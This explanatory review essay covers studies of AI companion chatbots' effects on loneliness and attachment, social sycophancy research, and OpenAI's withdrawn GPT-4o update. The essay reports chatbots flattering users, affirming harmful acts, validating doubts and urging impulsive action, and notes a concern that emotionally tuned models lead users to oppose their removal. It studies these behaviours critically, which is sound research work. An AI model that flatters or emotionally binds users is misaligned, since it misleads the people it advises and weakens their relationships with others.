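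Researchers have to follow people for much longer than an afternoon to find out what a chatbot's design does. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and followed up about a year later. Only 439 took part the second time, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted their analysis for the people who dropped out, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about who left and why.

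A survey of chatbot users can detect a loss of friends that no test of the chatbot's replies would reveal. But it cannot easily connect that loss to a design choice, because people who are already withdrawing from their friends may also use a companion chatbot more. A trial that gave similar people different versions of a chatbot could show whether the design contributed to the loss.

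## Whether design choices change users' wellbeing

Several teams have run trials that randomly assigned people to use different chatbots, or none, for two weeks to a month. In a large trial, the groups start out about equally lonely and sociable, so a difference between them at the end probably comes from the chatbot. The results suggest that a chatbot's manner changes how people feel about the chatbot much more than how their lives are going.

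### Text, voice and topic

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes with three kinds of conversation. One mode was text. The other two used voice, with a system prompt that made ChatGPT either professional and reserved or warm and expressive. Some participants could talk about anything, while others received a daily topic, either personal (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped technology).

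The design changed how long people talked. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Those who chose their own topics talked for about six minutes, and the others for about five. Of the 2,539 people who joined, only 981 finished, so some of these differences could reflect who stayed.

The effects on wellbeing are harder to interpret. For a given amount of use, people who used either voice ended the study slightly less lonely than people who used text, and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. On a loneliness scale of 1 to 4, the difference was 0.04 points for the neutral voice and 0.03 for the engaging one. Both are tiny compared with the standard deviation of participants' scores (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which was 0.77. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than free conversation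 did, but also less dependent.

Comparing people with the same amount of use partly undoes the random assignment, because the mode affected how long they talked. Six minutes a day was about average with the engaging voice but unusually long with text. A comparison at six minutes is therefore between typical voice users and heavy text users, who may have been lonelier for other reasons. Comparing the full groups as randomly assigned, regardless of time spent, would give a more reliable estimate of the effect of voice.

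The modes also differed in what ChatGPT said. According to automated classifiers, it wrote empathetic replies in 47% of its text messages, compared with 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral one. It ignored a user's discomfort or need for space in 14% of messages in the engaging voice and 3% in text. Adding a voice alone therefore might not reproduce the result.

The researchers also randomly assigned voice users a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Those given a voice of the opposite sex were lonelier and more dependent at the end. The coefficient for loneliness was 0.17, more than four times the coefficients for the neutral and engaging voices compared with text. For dependence it was 0.16, compared with 0.07 for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging one. The researchers found this while examining many personal characteristics, so the result needs replication before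 designers rely on it.

### Heavy use and loneliness

The best-known result of the trial is that people who used ChatGPT more finished lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how much to talk beyond the minimum, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, a man whose closest friend moved away in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and seen fewer people as a result, and adjusting for his starting scores would not account for the move.

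In OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that chatbot use and socialising were linked in two ways. People who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and longer use went with a decline in socialising (−0.22). Squaring the second figure shows that time spent with the chatbot accounts for about 5% of the variation in how people's socialising changed.

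On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or the time of year caused these changes.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs of emotion such as seeking support or using pet names, and received 4,076 survey replies. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, which assigned modes at random, voice users did not clearly show more emotion than text users. The researchers infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Similar self-selection could explain part of the link between heavy use and loneliness.

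Emotional use also varied widely between people. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most signs of emotional use appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations for most people, but in more than half for a few.

### Setting the dose

Instructing a chatbot to be "engaging" is an imprecise experimental method, because the instruction changes many things at once and users can override it in conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) developed a way to set the strength of one trait. They applied it to relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot builds a social bond, for instance by claiming feelings, disclosing things about itself or showing personal interest. The experiment tests some concerns from earlier work that Kirk led on socioaffective alignment.

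A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ (lambda) sets the dose, meaning how much of the vector is added to the model. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 its replies are strongly relationship-seeking, and at −1 they are cold and formal. To find the vector, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the model favour relationship-seeking replies and subtracting it made the model favour relationship-avoiding ones. They applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

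In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, but about equally coherent. The researchers also simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a somewhat wider range than the trials used. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models had also become more sycophantic. Participants who received a friendlier chatbot therefore probably received a more flattering one too, and the trials cannot fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

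In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each was randomly assigned one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a topic (their emotional lives or British policy), and a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started the trial completed it. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session under the same range of conditions and answered further questions a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the two are weaker than comparisons within either.

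### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to seek it). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each session to rate how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which people reported each week by rating how sad they felt that their conversations were over. All these ratings ran from 0 to 100.

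In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people gradually found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

Separation distress was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions over the month. It rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. By the end, people who had used a relationship-seeking version also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after the researchers adjusted for their initial intentions. A single session had no detectable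 effect on these intentions a month later, so repeated use seems to matter.

Attachment often deepens in a good friendship as the novelty fades, so this pattern need not be a bad sign. Kirk and colleagues are more worried that people grew more attached over the month while feeling less understood, especially with the friendlier versions. On average, people still felt about 10 points more understood with those versions.

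Some of the reported sadness may have been about losing a paid, pleasant routine, since 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study. The researchers therefore also tested behaviour by letting participants choose, at the end, between finishing immediately and spending extra time, unpaid, saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye, and people were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session. But the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not clearly differ overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The behavioural evidence that friendliness creates attachment is therefore weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

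The friendlier versions also moved participants' view of the chatbot 14 points towards friend on a scale from tool to friend, though on average they still placed it nearer to tool. AI systems in general seemed 11 points more conscious to them, and they were 5 points more inclined to believe that such systems really are conscious.

The chatbot's memory had surprisingly little effect. People noticed when it remembered them, but this moved them only 3 points towards seeing it as a friend and made no difference to how much they liked it. This is some evidence against the theory that such relationships feel mutual because of a sense of shared history, at least over four weeks.

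### Why the strongest dose was not the most attaching

Liking, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims too much emotion or experience may put people off in a similar way.

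A company that wants to reduce attachment could therefore increase it by toning down an extremely effusive chatbot only a little. The researchers also had an AI model score 100 chatbot models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, so further increases could bring commercial models closer to the peak.

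The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the trial tested no dose between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1. The curve also describes only one model with one steering vector. The results are stronger evidence that more friendliness does not always mean more attachment than that any particular level is safe or dangerous.

### Effects on emotional and social health

At the start and end of the month, participants completed questionnaires on wellbeing, depression, anxiety, loneliness and social ties. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). A confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fits the data.

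These null results are informative because the trial was large enough to make an average effect of even 0.1 standard deviations unlikely, which is half the size psychologists conventionally call small. Friendlier versions did slightly improve people's mood immediately after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

People assigned to discuss their emotions finished with slightly lower emotional health than people assigned to discuss policy, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, because people who discussed emotions for a month did about as well as people who had only one session, while those who discussed policy did slightly better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest an opportunity cost, in which people would have benefited more from spending that time on something else. This explanation relies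 on a comparison between trials, and people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

The result resembles Fang and colleagues' finding that personal topics left people slightly lonelier. But in both trials, researchers told people to discuss personal matters on a schedule. Someone who turns to a chatbot after a bad day may benefit more, or may be in a worse state to begin with.

### How to read a "number needed to harm"

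Group averages can hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted two lines for each participant, showing how liking and wanting changed over the month. Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to like it less but want it more, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependency forming.

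They then borrowed a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version for a month instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more would be expected to show the pattern. The reported odds ratio of 1.28 is consistent with risks of about 25.2% and 20.8%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points, or about one in 23. Among a million users, that would mean about 43,000 more people showing the pattern. When the researchers compared people who discussed emotions with a relationship-seeking version to people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one, the figure fell from 23 to 11, meaning a larger difference in risk.

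"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted. A participant fits the pattern if liking fell and wanting rose by any amount, so someone whose ratings barely moved can count the same as someone who became miserable without the chatbot. The researchers classified people using only these ratings, not any measure of health, and the friendlier versions had no detectable average effect on health. The evidence for the figure of 23 is also fairly weak, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. It is reasonable to treat the pattern as an early warning and to study it for longer than a month.

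### What people would do without the chatbot

Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' trials used a chatbot, so the researchers could compare designs but not easily tell whether people would be better off with something else. To address this, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The games gave the control group a daily activity that involved language but no companion.

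Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. A smaller benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed, so this null result is much less informative than Kirk and colleagues'.

Among Replika users, Guingrich and Graziano found that people with a stronger desire for company attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, and that those who did so reported a greater impact on their dealings with other people. The measure of impact did not record direction, so a user who thought Replika had greatly helped her friendships scored the same as one who thought it had greatly damaged them. The study also did not randomly vary how human the chatbot seemed. The finding helps identify people whom a companion may affect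 strongly, but it does not show whether it will benefit them.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that word games were more habit-forming than Replika at a four-week follow-up. This is evidence against the idea that AI companions are addictive for everyone, but we can learn little from it about people who seek one out.

SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial led by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li, in which nearly 300 first-year students each spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a highly supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became measurably less lonely. The chatbot did about as well as the journal, even though its makers had designed it to be an ideal friend.

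Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked the assistants' websites with a browser extension. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people face to face. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not detectably change. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), but adjusting for this gave similar results. The effect on social contact may also partly reflect people making a special effort to see friends because they knew they were giving up a chatbot.

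Most of these participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as recipes or ideas for work. If this explains the result, even an impersonal assistant can reduce contact between people by being convenient. That fits Morrow's argument that technology changes what people do by making some things easier. It also suggests that removing a chatbot's claims of affection would solve only part of the problem. People who used AI more each day did not benefit more from giving it up, though people who had held their accounts for longer did. This is some evidence against the view that more time with AI causes more loneliness.

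### A chatbot built for treatment

Kirk and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-purpose AI that people use for emotional support, and exclude chatbots trained for therapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested one such chatbot, Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College developed to treat mental illness. The researchers recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them Therabot for four weeks while the others stayed on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by about 6 points with Therabot and by less than 3 on the waiting list. Anxiety also improved more with Therabot.

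The trial differed from the others in several ways besides the chatbot's purpose, so purpose may not be the reason for the better result. Its participants were unwell and so had more room to improve than a sample of the general public. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety. Most importantly, people on a waiting list know they are receiving no treatment, so the comparison includes the benefit of getting attention and expecting to recover. Guingrich and Graziano's control group, by contrast, had a daily activity.

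The trial is therefore good evidence that Therabot, as the team delivered it, was better than waiting. To find out whether its design caused the benefit, researchers would have to give similar patients either Therabot or an ordinary assistant and monitor both groups in the same way.

### The survey of Character.AI users

A survey can reach people who have chosen a companion for themselves, whereas trials assign chatbots to people who may not want them. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), the journal version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who talk to the characters on Character.AI. It measured wellbeing with a questionnaire on how well people feel they are thriving, and asked about their reasons for using chatbots, how intensively they used them, what they confided and how many friends and relatives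 they could talk to.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), intense chatbot use at first seemed to go with higher wellbeing, but the pattern differed between kinds of user. Intensive users who found their use meaningful or took pride in it tended to do well. Among people with few friends and relatives to turn to, intense use went with lower wellbeing, most strongly if they used chatbots mainly for companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with chatbots also reported lower wellbeing, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with higher wellbeing.

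The headline's "may worsen" goes beyond what a single survey can show. Companions might lead isolated people to withdraw further, but unhappy people might also turn to companions. Something else, such as illness or bereavement, might lead people both to use a chatbot more and to feel worse. This could especially explain the result on confiding, because people in trouble have more painful things to confide.

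Heavy users of a companion chatbot can have lower average wellbeing than other people even if the chatbot has no effect on anybody. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have recently lost someone close. Their wellbeing averages 40 out of 100, and everyone else's averages 60. If 60 of the bereaved and 90 of the other 900 use the chatbot heavily, the heavy users' average wellbeing is (60 × 40 + 90 × 60) ÷ 150, or 52, while the average among the remaining 850 people is about 59. Researchers who surveyed them would find a gap of about 7 points that the chatbot did not cause. They could remove it by comparing bereaved people with each other, but only if they had asked about bereavement.

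Surveying the same people more than once lets researchers see which change came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries in which loneliness and chatbot use seemed to influence each other, with lonely people turning to chatbots and those who did later becoming lonelier. *Living with AI Companions*, a year-long follow-up of Character.AI users, found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. Both results make harm more plausible, but an event between surveys, such as losing a job, can still lead someone first to a chatbot and later away from friends.

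None of these surveys isolates the effect of a single design choice, because Character.AI's users differ from non-users in many ways, and its characters differ from ordinary assistants in personality, role-play and interface.

### What average results leave out

| Study | What differed | People and length | Outcomes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; type of conversation | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Loneliness, social contact, dependence, problematic use | Voice lengthened conversations; differences in wellbeing were tiny and adjusted for time of use |
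| Kirk and colleagues | Dose of relationship-seeking; topic; memory | 2,028 British adults, 4 weeks; 1,506 others, one session | Appeal, attachment, emotional and social health | Relationship-seeking raised attachment, but its appeal faded and health did not detectably change |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Loneliness, social health | No significant overall effect |
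| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot or a waiting list | 210 adults with symptoms or at risk, 4 weeks | Depression, anxiety, eating disorders | Symptoms improved more with Therabot |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 625 ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | Loneliness, social contact, wellbeing | Loneliness fell; general wellbeing did not detectably change |
| *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* | Nothing assigned; users chose | 1,131 Character.AI users, one survey | Thriving | Intense use went with lower wellbeing among people with few social ties |

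The best-established effects of design are on users' relationship with the chatbot. Relationship-seeking behaviour by a chatbot makes users more attached to it, more inclined to see it as a friend and more interested in AI companionship later, but it has no detectable average effect on their emotional or social health over a month. The evidence that heavy use makes people lonely is still mostly correlational, although Zhao and colleagues' trial gives some reason to think that ordinary assistants displace human contact.

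The average change can be close to zero even when a few people are seriously harmed. If one user in 50 lost a full standard deviation of emotional health and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, well within Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval. The average would also be close to zero if a chatbot helped some people as much as it hurt others.

Rarer harms would probably not appear in a trial. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania held among the 2,028 participants, only one or two would show such signs. About 800 participants used a relationship-seeking version in the main trial. The researchers gave everyone a button for reporting harm, and participants used it only to report technical problems. But even if a particular harm affects none of 800 people, its true rate could be as high as about 3 in 800, or just under 0.4%.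 Among 100 million users, that rate would mean 375,000 people.

The participants also used chatbots under unusually safe conditions, for a few minutes a day, with weekly advice and a definite end. The most emotionally engaged ChatGPT users identified by Phang and colleagues decided for themselves how long to use it. Researchers could not ethically give an isolated person a chatbot they expected to do harm, but they could recruit people who already rely heavily on a companion chatbot, offer a random half of them a more reserved version, and follow both groups for a year. They would have to choose carefully how reserved to make it, since an only slightly more reserved version might strengthen the attachment.

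## Whether users' preferences show what is good for them

For some products, users' ratings are fairly reliable evidence of what is good for them, because users can see the results. People who use a meal planner soon find out whether they can cook the recipes. But someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend usually rates the advice before acting on it, and may never learn how different advice would have turned out. Many people who rely on a companion chatbot would probably turn down a more reserved version and rate their current one higher, but that may not show that its maker set the right goal.

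### Flattering advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied "social sycophancy" in advice of this kind. A model is socially sycophantic when it affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. It can do this even while disagreeing with the user, as when it replies to "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

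The researchers gave a total of 11,587 messages to 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Another model judged whether each reply approved of what the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models approved 48% more than people, who approved 39% of the time. The models also approved in 51% of cases taken from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and 47% of the time when users described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto their work.

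Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be the average of the other three, which would make it a gap in percentage points. The relative increase is undefined for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers who had blamed the writer. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not, over eight exchanges. The table shows how people who received flattery differed from the others, in points on a scale of 1 to 7.

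| Measure | Imagined quarrel, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, varying stated source (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

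Flattery made people feel 25% to 62% more in the right and made them 10% to 28% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. People still rated the flattering advice as better.

A warm, human-like tone made no detectable difference to how people judged the quarrel. Telling them that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not protect them from its influence. Flattery affected people more if they thought the adviser was objective, and participants often used words like "fair" and "honest" to describe chatbots that had merely echoed them.

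The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate how much flattery raised people's confidence from how much criticism lowered it. Each person also saw only one kind of advice, so "preferred" means one group gave higher ratings than another. Someone who saw both replies might choose the critical one.

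In the live chats, nobody established who was in the wrong. Some participants may have had good reason not to apologise, in which case the flattering chatbot gave them sound advice. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem, but people had less at stake in them. The phrase "promotes dependence" in the title also overstates the evidence, since people only said, after one exchange or conversation, that they were more likely to return.

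Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter that *Science* published in July 2026. Meng objected that people are also likely to be sycophantic, so highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to what people hear in real life (quoted in Simanaitis 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect a chatbot to play. They had compared the models with people who had no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether close friends would flatter as much as the models did.

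This answer suits a chatbot that people consult as a mediator. But a friend may reasonably take someone's side on a bad evening, so siding with the user could be a fault in a mediator and acceptable in a chatbot that acts as a friend. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily* (2026), the computer scientist Mikel Galar called the evidence solid but wanted the results repeated with more diverse groups.

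### How ratings become a design goal

A company can use thumbs-up votes as a reward signal in preference training, which teaches the model to write what people approve of on first reading. The company then tries the new model on a small share of its users and releases it if they rate it well and come back. A flattering model can succeed in both the training and the trial. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how such models can exploit quirks in people's judgement to produce responses that look preferable without being better.

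Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot that advises people about quarrels, each on 100 people. In each group, 40 people were mostly in the right and 60 mostly in the wrong. Both versions support the 40, who rate the advice 8 out of 10. The agreeable version also supports the other 60, who rate its advice 8 too. The frank version tells those 60 that they owe an apology, and they rate its advice 6.

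A month later, 30 of the 40 users of each version who were in the right have made up with the other person. Among the 60 who were in the wrong, 12 users of the agreeable version have made up, compared with 30 users of the frank one. The company asks everyone to rate the advice again. People who have made up rate it 8, and the rest rate it 4.

| | Agreeable version | Frank version |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating after the first session | 8.0 | 6.8 |
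| Quarrels mended after a month | 42 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Average rating after a month | 5.7 | 6.4 |

If the company chose by first-session ratings, it would release the agreeable version, and 18 more people in every hundred would still be quarrelling a month later. A trial with a million users would only measure the misleading 1.2-point gap more precisely. These numbers are invented, but Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots lost some of their appeal over a month, which suggests that first impressions can mislead real companies too.

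### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI says it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

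OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its hands-on testers explicitly named it as a problem with the update. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but the company gave more weight to users' favourable reactions in its trial.

*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. Users in the trial returned more often to the version that staff called HH. OpenAI says it examines usage patterns, among other things, in such trials, but it attributes the decision more generally to positive signals from users.

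Users also helped to expose the mistake. According to a passage from the newspaper quoted in varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH and complained about its flattery right away. They may not have been typical of the people in the trial, but they were judging how the chatbot behaved in general, whereas a thumbs-up records only that someone liked one reply.

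OpenAI afterwards committed to blocking a release over problems of behaviour or personality, even when trials with users look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Doing so would have helped the company with the quarrel chatbot, but long-term users may also have grown attached to a chatbot.

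### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the older model for paying customers. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update to GPT-4o more than three months earlier, but critics considered the version that remained too flattering as well.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person called its sudden loss a huge blow to their creative business. Another credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so these percentages describe a small group of determined protesters.

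*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's manner and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement; a post could give two reasons. Many protesters were therefore claiming a right to decide, either as well as or instead of saying that the model was good for them.

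OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) had announced that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models offered a friendly style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, it understates demand, because most of them could not choose GPT-4o without paying. Entrepreneur reports that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI mention GPT-4o.

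The protesters had more experience of GPT-4o than people who rate a first conversation, so their opinion is better evidence. But people would protest in much the same way whether a chatbot had helped them or made them dependent. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Skybrian quotes a report in *The Guardian* that many of GPT-4o's defenders regard such criticism as a moral panic.

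OpenAI could have learned more by withdrawing the model from randomly chosen groups of volunteers at different times and tracking how they fared. If those who lost it first were soon sleeping as well as those who still had it, and seeing friends more often, that would suggest dependence. If they were still worse off six months later, the protesters' account would look much stronger.

### What people would want if they knew more

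Even desire theory, which holds that people's lives go well when they get what they want, gives designers reason to distrust users' ratings. People choose a product for what they believe it will give them. If a woman wants a fair opinion and receives flattery that she mistakes for one, she hasn't got what she wanted, however highly she rates it. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who called flattering chatbots fair, seem to have been in this position.

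The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in "Facts and Values" (1986) that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want them to want. Suppose a man learned that his chatbot would have supported him whatever he had done, and that people who receive such support are less inclined to apologise. He might still want its support on the evening after a funeral, but not when deciding whether to leave his wife. He could not express that difference through a single overall rating or personality setting.

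Nobody can observe what a fully informed user would want, so a company has to guess, and it may profit from guessing wrong. It could reduce the guesswork by showing people a flattering and a frank reply to the same message, each labeled as such, and asking which kind they want in future. Their answer would be closer to an informed choice than a thumbs-up is. It would not be conclusive, since people who like to think they can take frankness may ask for it and then give frank replies low ratings.

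A chatbot may also partly create a user's taste for agreement, as Kirk and colleagues warn. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, and asked why such adapted preferences should guide decisions about welfare. Friends, schools and books also shape what people want, so outside influence alone doesn't make a preference worthless. A fairer test is whether the user would accept how the preference arose. If she learned that a company had tuned the chatbot to bring her back every day, and resented it, her fondness for its replies would be weaker evidence that they were good for her.

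### Paternalism and the right to choose

Paternalism means restricting people's choices for their own good. A protester whom Lai quotes compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" The complaint is a serious one even if the protester was wrong about GPT-4o. Adults may eat badly or stay with dull partners, and others can respect them without believing they have chosen well.

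In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the bridge is dangerous and still wants to risk it, Mill thought others should normally let him. By this reasoning, a company may stop a chatbot from passing off flattery as a fair opinion, but it has much less reason to refuse an adult who knowingly asks for an hour of uncritical encouragement before an audition.

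Informing people may not be enough to protect them, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were swayed even when they knew the adviser was an AI. However, nobody told them that the AI would take their side whatever they had done, and a clearer warning might work better. Mill's argument also applies poorly to children and to people experiencing delusions, who may be unable to judge the risk.

Flattery can also affect people who never chose it, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology because the agent sided with the user. A designer who limits flattery for the friend's sake is not being paternalistic. This is only a modest reason to limit it, though, because we don't stop people from taking their quarrels to a sister who will take their side.

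People who want a warm companion do not necessarily want a flattering one. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone did not change people's judgements, so a chatbot could in principle tell someone kindly that they were wrong. Makers may find this hard, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models agreed with false beliefs more often, and Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make a chatbot seem less empathetic. Even so, offering adults a choice of tone is much easier to defend than giving them all a chatbot that hides its bias in their favour.

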